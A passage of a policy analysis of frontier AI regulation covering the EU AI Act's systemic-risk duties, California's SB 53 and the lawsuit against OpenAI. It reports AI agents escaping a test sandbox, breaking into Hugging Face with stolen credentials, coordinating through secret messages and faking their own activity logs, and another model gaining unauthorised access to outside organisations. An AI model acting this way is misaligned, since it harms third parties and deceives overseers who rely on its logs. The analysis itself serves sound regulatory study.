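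The damage estimate can understate the danger in two ways. First, if every company's models became twice as autonomous, each model's *A* would stay the same, because the scale is relative to the leader. The industry's total would then rise only with computing power, although the danger had grown. Mehta would supplement the total with capability tests and benchmark results, but METR is finding these harder to produce. Second, the formula gives almost no weight to a powerful model in a sealed test environment, which is where one of the summer's escapes began. Mehta sets a small minimum for reach to avoid this, but a model that can break out would need a larger one.

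Companies could also manipulate the numbers. Banks did this with their own risk models, and regulators eventually required a bank's own calculation of its risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of the standard one. Mehta proposes standard scoring tables and outside audits for the same purpose. But auditing a model would be harder than auditing a bank, because nobody keeps comparable accounts of what a model can do. Supervisors would have weeks or months to respond to a surge in AI, whereas a credit boom usually takes years. If they failed, no one could rescue the system as a central bank does when it lends to banks in a panic.

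Mehta worries that a government might use reports to the coordinator to spy on companies or to punish those out of political favour, and suggests legal limits on their use and a sunset clause. For now, though, the coordinator would have too little power, because the pilot would be voluntary and the American agencies Mehta has in mind, CAISI and the export-control bureau, can't compel anyone to report. Access would depend on goodwill, as it does for the UK institute.

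Mehta concedes that a critic could say the system looks rigorous but gives false assurance, since its metrics are "estimates layered on estimates". No one has tried the system yet. Mehta would test it mainly through staged emergencies, such as an insider trying to steal a company's internal AI agent, and measure how long it takes for someone to assess the report and how many of the recommended protections companies then adopt.

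## The European Union's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to look for dangers that could cause large-scale harm and reduce them, even if no such harm has ever occurred. Companies could ignore Mehta's pilot scheme, by contrast, because nobody would have the power to make them report. The Act's duties began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later and does so through its AI Office.

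### How a hypothesis becomes a duty

Under the Act, a systemic risk must meet three conditions. It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant effect on the EU market, because the model reaches many people or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

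The AI Act's duty can cover a catastrophic-risk hypothesis because it extends to "reasonably foreseeable" harm. Nobody has to show that the harm has happened or is even likely. In the Pfizer case, EU institutions had to assess a risk before taking precautions against it. The AI Act makes each developer do much of that assessment for its own model.

Officials can't test every model for high-impact capabilities, so the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model lacks these capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance because very many businesses use it.

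Article 55 of the Act gives the developers of these models four duties, according to a summary by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. Developers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against hacking and theft. Article 55 doesn't specify which dangers to test for or what level of safety to reach.

The Commission appointed independent experts to work out the details in a *Code of Practice* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Nine of them led the drafting of its safety and security chapter. They included Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal for safety standards. The Code is therefore not independent support for their views. Signing it is voluntary and doesn't conclusively prove that a company complies with the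 Act, but companies that don't sign must show compliance another way.

Companies that follow the Code must always assess four risks:

- **Weapons.** The model could make it much easier to carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or make such an attack more destructive.
- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
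- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation.** Someone could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The drafters assumed that these rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed the computing threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to raise the threshold or give developers a quick way to contest it.

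### Loss of control from start to finish

Suppose a developer that has signed the Code is training a model well above the threshold. It would deal with loss of control in six steps:

| Step | What the developer must do | What that could mean for loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Include the risk and write scenarios for it | The model copies its weights to an outside server and keeps running |
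| Analyse | Test the model and estimate the probability and severity of harm | Check whether the model can copy itself, evade oversight or hide an ability during a test |
| Set limits | Define measurable levels of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached | At the first level the model can copy itself with help, and at the second it needs none |
| Decide | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable | The model has reached the first level, so the developer isolates it before continuing |
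| Report | Justify the decision to the AI Office | Explain why the isolation is strong enough, and what would change that conclusion |
| Watch | Keep monitoring the model and repeat the assessment when something important changes | Reassess the model after it almost escapes |

The examples in the last column are only illustrations, because the developer writes its own scenarios and limits. But it can't omit loss of control on the ground that the idea is implausible. The Code's definition is broader than Bengio and colleagues', which covers only severe cases. A model that briefly resisted a shutdown would be relevant under the Code even if engineers regained control the same day.

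The developer may estimate the risk in words, such as "unlikely" for the probability and "high" for the impact. This avoids much of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to made-up percentages, but it also makes the estimate hard to check, since two companies can mean very different things by "unlikely".

The most demanding step is deciding whether to proceed with further development or release. The developer must allow a safety margin in case tests missed something, the model's abilities improve later or safeguards fail. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer must reduce it before proceeding. This may require adding safeguards, restricting the model or keeping it off the market, and the developer must then repeat the assessment.

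However, the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. CSET sees an advantage in making companies set their limits beforehand, because that stops them from adjusting their tolerance just before a launch. Companies can still revise their limits, as Anthropic did for novel weapons in August 2026, but signatories must record how and why they did so and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. The EU's duty is therefore stricter than a rule that only requires assessment, but less strict than a safety standard set by a regulator.

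The developer also has to estimate when one of its models will pass the highest level any of them has reached so far. This makes some forecasting mandatory, and the AI Office could later check how accurate the forecasts were.

A developer that neglects its duties risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The €15 million limit matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million. If it could earn more than that by releasing a model early, the fine alone might not deter it. But the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU, which could cost the company much more.

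A developer must investigate a danger that is merely foreseeable, but the Commission needs stronger evidence to use some of these powers. Before it can order specific safeguards, it must evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk.

### The dispute over the list

The rules changed a good deal during the nine months of drafting:

| | Earlier drafts | Final Code, July 2025 |
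|---|---|---|
| Risks that developers must always assess | Six in November 2024, four in March 2025 | The same four |
| Automated AI research | One of the six risks | An ability that can contribute to other risks |
| Risks to rights and democracy | Large-scale discrimination among the six, then optional in March 2025 | Developers must consider them and decide whether they are systemic |
| Evaluation by outsiders before release | Compulsory in March 2025 | Compulsory, with exceptions |
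| Precautionary principle | Based on a treaty article about the environment | Kept, without the reference to the treaty |

Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024) attacked the first list. Hugging Face hosts models for many small developers, so it had a commercial interest in how the rules would affect them. It called loss of control "a speculative notion without a clear definition or threat model" and considered biological and other weapons a remote concern. Its main worry was that such risks would crowd out likelier ones. The argument has three premises:

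1. Developers and regulators have limited time and money.
2. Rules about remote dangers use some of it up.
3. They would otherwise have spent it on likelier harms.

Therefore a list of remote dangers leaves people less safe.

Hugging Face thought the list missed the most likely source of large-scale harm, companies deploying unreliable AI in too many places. This could cause harm without anyone intending it or a model escaping. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers around the world, and badly written AI code in critical systems could do the same. A model that misreads people's records could wrongly deny thousands of them unemployment benefits.

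Hugging Face also objected that large developers had already chosen most of the listed risks for their own voluntary plans. These developers could pay for elaborate tests that outsiders could not check, whereas small companies depend on shared methods, which barely existed for these risks. Hugging Face proposed that developers should mainly supply information and that independent researchers should find out which risks are real and how to reduce them. This approach would be close to monitoring first, with a reporting duty to support it.

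The third premise needs more support than Hugging Face gave it. A developer that doesn't have to test for loss of control might spend the money on making its next model more capable. The premise is more convincing when applied to regulators. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the EU's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, and staff studying loss of control can't study benefits systems at the same time.

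The EU has other rules for many present harms, including the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, but it has postponed the high-risk rules. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that amendments to the Act moved their start date to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The duties on frontier developers stayed in force. This looks like what Hugging Face feared, but the Commission proposed the delay mainly because the technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready, which has little to do with catastrophic risks.

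CSET partly answers the complaint that the list suited the largest companies. It cites reviews that found hardly any developers had defined an acceptable level of risk, and that fewer than half of the firms in one review reported substantial tests for dangers such as biological terrorism. The Code therefore required much more than the companies were doing voluntarily, even if it covered familiar subjects.

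After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it was much harder to call a failure of containment speculative. But the models caused the damage by hacking, which Hugging Face had accepted as one of the better-supported risks on the list.

#### Rights and democracy

The draft of March 2025 drew the opposite complaint, that the list was too short. Eight of the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act, including the European Parliament's lead negotiator, Brando Benifei, wrote to technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen. They protested that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become entirely voluntary, which they called "dangerous, undemocratic" and contrary to what they had agreed. They feared, for example, that the developer of a very widely used model might adopt extreme political positions or make it easier to manipulate an election.

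The disagreement was about the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities". The politicians argued that high-impact capabilities determine which models the Act covers, and that the developer of a covered model must assess every systemic risk from it, including discrimination and disinformation, which the Act's preamble mentions.

The drafters read the phrase as a limit on which risks count. They said the core of the definition is that a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. Small, old models can also discriminate against job applicants, so on this reading ordinary discrimination would usually not qualify as a systemic risk.

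The phrase is part of the definition of a risk, which supports the drafters' reading. The preamble supports the politicians' reading, but it only helps to interpret the Act and can't override it. The final text is a compromise. Developers can't choose whether to treat loss of control as systemic. They must also consider risks to privacy, free expression, non-discrimination and democratic processes, but they need to go further only if they conclude that the risk is systemic.

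#### Whether the drafters went too far

In *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholar Martin Ebers argued that the March draft exceeded the Act. The draft would have required developers to get an outside assessment of systemic risks before release, whereas the Act requires them only to test their models, including by attacking them. The Commission can give the Code formal legal effect through an implementing act, but EU law doesn't allow such an act to amend or add to the legislation it implements. Ebers argued that elected legislators should decide whether to require outside assessment, not that it was a bad idea.

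Ebers also criticised the process, in which almost 1,000 participants worked to a very short timetable with hardly any rules and no meaningful input from Parliament. Companies can refuse to sign the Code, but Ebers expected it to influence enforcement anyway, and the AI Office may well use it as a yardstick for those that refuse.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson took almost the opposite view of outside assessment in *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice*. She complained that the draft let developers examine themselves too much, and cited the aircraft maker Boeing as a reason why every company needs external audits. She also opposed the assumption that only a few large companies could create systemic risks.

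Bryson also objected to the precautionary principle, which the draft described as "laid down" in Article 191 of an EU treaty. That article is about the environment, and Bryson argued that "artefacts are not like the ecosystem" because people design them. The people who build, buy and deploy artefacts are therefore, in Bryson's view, responsible for what the artefacts do.

The legal part of this objection is only half right, because EU courts had long applied the precautionary principle beyond the environment, including in the Pfizer case. The point about design is a good reason to make developers responsible but a weaker reason to reject precaution, because training can give a model abilities its designers didn't expect. The final Code keeps the principle for risks that can't be fully assessed from the available data, and asks developers to consider current trends in research and adoption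 when they look for risks.

### The monitoring inside the Act

The duties depend on evidence, and the Act has three main ways of producing it. One is a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model below the computing threshold has high-impact capabilities. The Commission may then evaluate the model, but it doesn't have to.

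The panel is still new and met in person for the first time on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. In 2025, the drafters of the Code had complained that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following the frontier of AI and working out what it meant for regulation. The office has since done some of this work. In November, it presented a review of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to an advisory group, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

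Incident reports are the second source. The *Code of Practice* sets deadlines that depend on the harm:

| What the model contributed to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

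The time limit for reporting an incident starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its models badly may report much later. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.

The Act's own definition of a serious incident is narrower. It covers deaths, serious damage, disrupted infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights, but not a cyberattack or a model's escape in itself. It also refers to AI systems, meaning finished products, whereas Article 55 covers the models inside them. The Code fills much of this gap, but only for companies that follow it. A developer that doesn't follow the Code could argue that it need not report a model that escaped without causing any of the listed harms.

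Even the Code sets no deadline for reporting a near miss on its own. If a model tries to copy its weights to an outside server and a firewall stops it, the developer must consider the attempt in its own assessment, but must send the AI Office an updated report only if the attempt seriously undermines its case that the risk is acceptable. Near misses would be some of the best early evidence about loss of control, so regulators could go without the information that people who favour monitoring first rely on.

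Periodic review is the third source. As passed in 2024, the Act provides for a full evaluation by August 2029 and every four years after that, though the Commission can change the computing threshold sooner. The drafters recommended updating the Code more often, perhaps every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases. At the rate METR estimated in November, models' time horizons would grow about a hundredfold in two years. Developers must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Horizons would roughly triple in that time, so these reports are much more likely than the formal reviews to keep up with the models.

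### Enforcement since August 2026

Most leading Western developers had signed the Code by the time the duties began in 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign but must still obey the Act. It argued that the Code went far beyond the Act, the same objection Ebers had made to the draft.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which the drafters had asked for.

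It is less clear how quickly the EU learned of the summer's incidents. 高 reports Benifei's complaint that the EU found out about the attack on Hugging Face from "a company blog post". But Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU under the AI Act. Both could be true if the notice came late or went only to the Commission. OpenAI did fail to report a separate incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Act required a report and that the EU has admitted it never received one.

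On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He also raised the possibility of recalling models, the first time the Commission had publicly done so in connection with particular incidents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their own cases. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. In *'AI must remain under human direction'*, Constantin (2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said the first requests to leading developers had covered outside evaluation, the monitoring of models in use, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't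 break out of.

People who spoke to Bloomberg said formal proceedings could begin in December or January. But on 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted the Commission as saying that it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined OpenAI or Anthropic or ordered any changes.

This is slow compared with the pace of AI development. About five months will have passed between the attack on Hugging Face and the earliest date for proceedings. Open-weight models catch up so quickly that one with similar hacking abilities could be free to download by the time the Commission decides what OpenAI should have done.

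#### Whether the Act covers testing

The most serious legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The escapes happened during testing, so lawyers doubt that the duties apply. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape.

The Commission told Soares that developers must manage a model's systemic risks, including loss of control, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This is plausible for a model that is later sold, because the developer's risk assessment has to cover how the model was built. It is harder to apply to a model that never leaves the laboratory because, as Brussels legal researcher Gianmarco Gori pointed out to Soares, the Act is a product law, built around putting things on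 the market.

The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase seems to describe planned trials of a product. It does not obviously include an agent that breaks out of a closed test and attacks a real company.

The Commission may instead treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, an interpretation Bloomberg's sources said was possible. When they signed the Code, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to manage risks throughout development. But if Ebers is right that the Code can't add to the Act, the Commission can't enforce promises that go beyond the Act.

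The case also matters outside the EU. If testing is exempt, the strictest law on loss of control would not apply during testing, which is when models have escaped. A developer would have to assess the risk before selling a model, but the model could already have caused harm by then.

Even a clear legal power might have little effect. The Commission can recall a model, but a recall doesn't help if the model hasn't been released. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could also say it had shut the model down and moved on to another. Pandit suggested that regulators consider restricting models' internet access until the company has fixed the problem. Benifei thinks the AI Office already has enough power and mainly lacks staff, expertise and political support. The drafters of the Code had wanted 100 people in the office's safety unit.

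### Duties at home and monitoring abroad

The EU imposes duties on developers that want to sell in its market, but internationally it has mostly had to settle for proposing more monitoring. In October, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the EU had backed a plan for an international body to monitor AI safety. Finland and Norway led the initiative, and 20 other countries signed it. Virkkunen promised to keep seeking a global agreement on AI security, but acknowledged that the United States opposes international regulation. President Trump has called existential risks from AI a "hoax".

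A body without American support would have trouble getting access to most of the leading models, as the UK institute did in September. The EU can demand information from any company that sells a covered model in Europe, but it would have to keep much of that information confidential. It could therefore share general findings with the new body more easily than details of a particular model.

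## The United States: from disclosure rules to proposed safety standards

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so the states have written most of the binding rules. California's rules matter most because many leading developers have their headquarters there. The state legislature first passed a bill that set a safety standard, but the governor vetoed it. The legislature then passed a milder bill that mainly requires disclosure. Less than seven months after that law took effect, OpenAI's models attacked another company, and state officials said OpenAI had no duty to report the attack.

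### The bill that California rejected

California's SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, reached the governor in 2024. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a weapon built with a model's help or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Before training a model above the bill's size threshold, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

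Opponents of the bill objected that nothing like this had ever happened. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that eight of California's members of Congress wrote to the governor calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical", and that some technology executives called them science fiction. OpenAI also opposed the bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, but for different reasons. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost. He argued that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it would have applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using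 the model in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

The complaint about size is reasonable, but it applies equally to the law Newsom signed a year later, which uses the same computing threshold. The complaint about settings looks weaker after July 2026, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were being tested and no customer had put them to a high-risk use.

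### Trust but verify

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose an alternative. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as the first priorities, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

The experts called their approach "trust but verify". Ziosi (2026) explains the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment. Companies have much of the relevant expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies then check what the companies say. The approach is meant to ease the evidence dilemma, because the disclosures give legislators evidence for later rules.

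SB 53, Wiener's second bill, turned these recommendations into law, but it relies much more on trust than on verification. Shortly before it passed, legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits, limited some kinds of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the result as "a very light-touch approach".

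| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Level of safety | Reasonable care, and no release if the risk is unreasonable | None, but large developers must follow their own plans |
| Emergency shutdown | The developer must be able to do it before training begins | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year | Not required, but the plan must describe any use of outsiders |
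| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have capped the penalty for a first violation at $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train, the least expensive model it would have covered. Ziosi calls SB 53 a critical first step and says California still needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it learns of serious incidents. Some of the study's contributors and advisers have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports, so they know the subject well but are not entirely independent of it.

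### What SB 53 requires

In the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk has to be "foreseeable and material". The developer's model must be likely to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

- **Weapons.** The model gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
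- **Unsupervised crime.** With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- **Escape.** The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out harm from information that people could easily have found elsewhere, harm from lawful federal government activity, and falls in share prices. It also leaves out harm that builds up over many small incidents, however large the total.

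Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish basic facts about the model when they release it, report critical safety incidents, and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also write, publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risk, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. In it, they must explain which capabilities they consider dangerous, what safeguards they use and how they protect unreleased weights. The plan must also cover models that only the company's own staff use, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight.

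With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. If it changes its plan substantially, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable but doesn't set a required level of safety for models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including assessments of loss of control. If the accusation is right, OpenAI broke the law even if nobody was hurt. But companies can protect themselves from such accusations by promising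 less.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the penalty clause names only large developers. For a company that has just passed $500 million in annual sales, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that amount. The EU could fine the same company up to 3% of its annual sales.

The law also adds whistleblower protections, but only for employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who found a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

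### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that it had detected and stopped an intrusion into its systems. The attack was unusually automated and involved more than 17,000 separate actions. Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible, and Booth reports that it had gone to the police.

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives the company's account. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack and had deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking anyone. The test was supposed to be isolated from the internet, but the models got out, reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in, partly by using stolen credentials. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable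 one that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI had told them to hack inside the test, but nobody had told them to leave it or to attack a real company.

In August METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an outside investigation. According to Mission Local, the investigation found that about 1,200 AI agents discovered a place where agents were leaving each other secret messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. Some agents faked parts of their own activity logs.

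OpenAI had limited the investigation to one covering 18 days in June and July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. The public therefore knows a good deal about what the models did, but much less about why nobody at OpenAI stopped them.

### Whether OpenAI had to report it

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the attack clearly fails to fit three of them:

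| Kind of incident | What the law requires | The July attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with weights | Someone gets at a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured | Nobody was hurt |
| Catastrophe | A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm | It was an unsupervised cyberattack, but with no reported damage anywhere near $1 billion |
| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
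| Deception | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and this shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased | Arguable |

The deception clause is the only one that doesn't require harm. The fake logs and secret messages look like deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring. But the clause doesn't apply to deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI's models were in an evaluation.

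The law excludes tests designed to bring out deception, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. The exclusion is therefore narrower than KQED suggests when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. OpenAI could answer that it practically invited the models to get around controls by running a hacking test with the filters off, but it had not invited them to fake their logs.

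Whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk is harder to determine, and a court could reasonably decide either way. The models had carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer, two of the three routes to catastrophe in the law's definition. But their actions seem to have been aimed only at getting the answers to a test, and the damage was limited.

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Snow's office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. But the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, considers it unclear whether any of the past year's incidents were reportable, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?*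 (2026). Her office's view fits the law's wording better, because Snow is right about three of the clauses but too confident about the one on deception.

The EU's law may have applied more broadly. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the same attack reportable under that law, though future attacks may not be.

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack, and the bill's text gives him some support. Its definition of an incident included a model autonomously doing something no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could still have disputed the increase in risk, but it could not have relied on the exception for evaluations. Whether the bill would have prevented the attack is much more speculative. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thinks its audits and safety duties would have helped.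 Its shutdown requirement probably wouldn't have, since OpenAI learned of the attack only after Hugging Face had stopped it.

California's law also has a weakness as a monitoring system. Three of its four kinds of incident require someone to be hurt or a catastrophe to happen, so officials hear about most dangers only after the harm. Newsom's office has defended SB 53 as a law designed to be updated. The law does require the state's technology department to recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, but only to the definitions that decide which models and companies it covers, not to the definition of an incident.

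### What the attack shows

The attack shows that problems people could call hypothetical before July can occur at a leading developer. Containment failed in a test the developer regarded as isolated. Hundreds of agents worked together on something nobody asked for and hid some of what they did. The victim noticed before the company did, which shows that the company's monitoring was poor.

The incident doesn't show that an escaped model would cause mass deaths. Nobody died, and Hugging Face could defend itself without help. Booth plausibly argues that the same behaviour could have been much worse in a hospital or a power grid, but the models had no known reason to attack either. Under Bengio and colleagues' three conditions, the models had some ability to get around control and some tendency to do so, but no reported access to anything through which they could do catastrophic damage.

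The attack also provides little evidence of how models behave in ordinary use, because OpenAI had removed the filters it puts on its products. California's attorney general says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Nobody outside the company knows how many tests it ran, so outsiders can't tell whether such failures were common or rare.

Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that the alarm was a mistake because OpenAI hadn't restricted the agents properly and they followed a logical path to an outside server. Higgins also argues that frightened observers repeated a story that suits AI companies because it makes their products look powerful. The point about restrictions is largely right, and the British minister Kanishka Narayan said something similar about the summer's incidents. But it's odd to conclude that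 the agents weren't hacking, since using stolen credentials to enter someone else's system is hacking even if the agents were poorly restricted.

The attorney general agrees with Higgins that the attack was foreseeable but draws the opposite conclusion, that OpenAI should therefore have prevented it.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August, a month after its disclosure, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), the changes would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. They would also require protections against models that circumvent the developers' own internal security.

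This would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. It also avoids the law's biggest flaw because it wouldn't require anyone to be hurt. But it could miss some cases of loss of control. A model that copied itself to a rented server, or shut down a hospital's computers without reading any files, might not compromise anyone's confidential information.

OpenAI's motives are open to question, since it had opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. The journalist Pranav Dixit offered a cynical reading, that OpenAI gets to advertise its unreleased models' hacking skills and then take credit for slowing them down. Calvin found some of OpenAI's account of its own record funny but welcomed the request, because many policymakers still find it strange that a model could be dangerous before release. Even if the request was self-serving, it shows that OpenAI, which knows its own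 costs well, judged that it could accept a duty to monitor models in training.

The legislative session was about to end, and the law's threshold of 50 deaths or injuries was still in place in December. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Newsom issued an executive order in September that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. A governor can use an executive order to tell state agencies what to prepare, which is faster than passing a law, but can't use one to create a new penalty for developers.

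### California sues

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53.

The unfair-competition claim is mainly about whether OpenAI was honest about its testing. The company had assured people that it tested dangerous models under strict control with constant monitoring. According to the complaint, it broke its own policies, left safeguards out of its experiments and, in the weeks before the attack, missed signs that agents had already escaped. A court can decide whether OpenAI's statements were misleading without taking a position on catastrophic risk.

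The nuisance claim is more ambitious. In California a public nuisance is, roughly, something that unreasonably harms or obstructs a whole community or a large number of people. Bonta argues that OpenAI's way of testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. State courts have accepted broad nuisance claims before, as in 2017, when an appeal court held paint companies responsible for lead paint they had promoted for use in homes. But lead paint had already poisoned many children, and in 2021 a California judge rejected a similar claim against opioid makers. OpenAI can argue that its models harmed a few organisations and that the danger to everyone else is a prediction.

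Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the state is also asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each loss of control counted as one violation, 80 of them would cost each defendant only $200,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people a company misled. The order to change its practices could matter more than the money, because the judge would in effect be setting a safety standard for one company.

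OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It said in a statement to the Associated Press that it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta says the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

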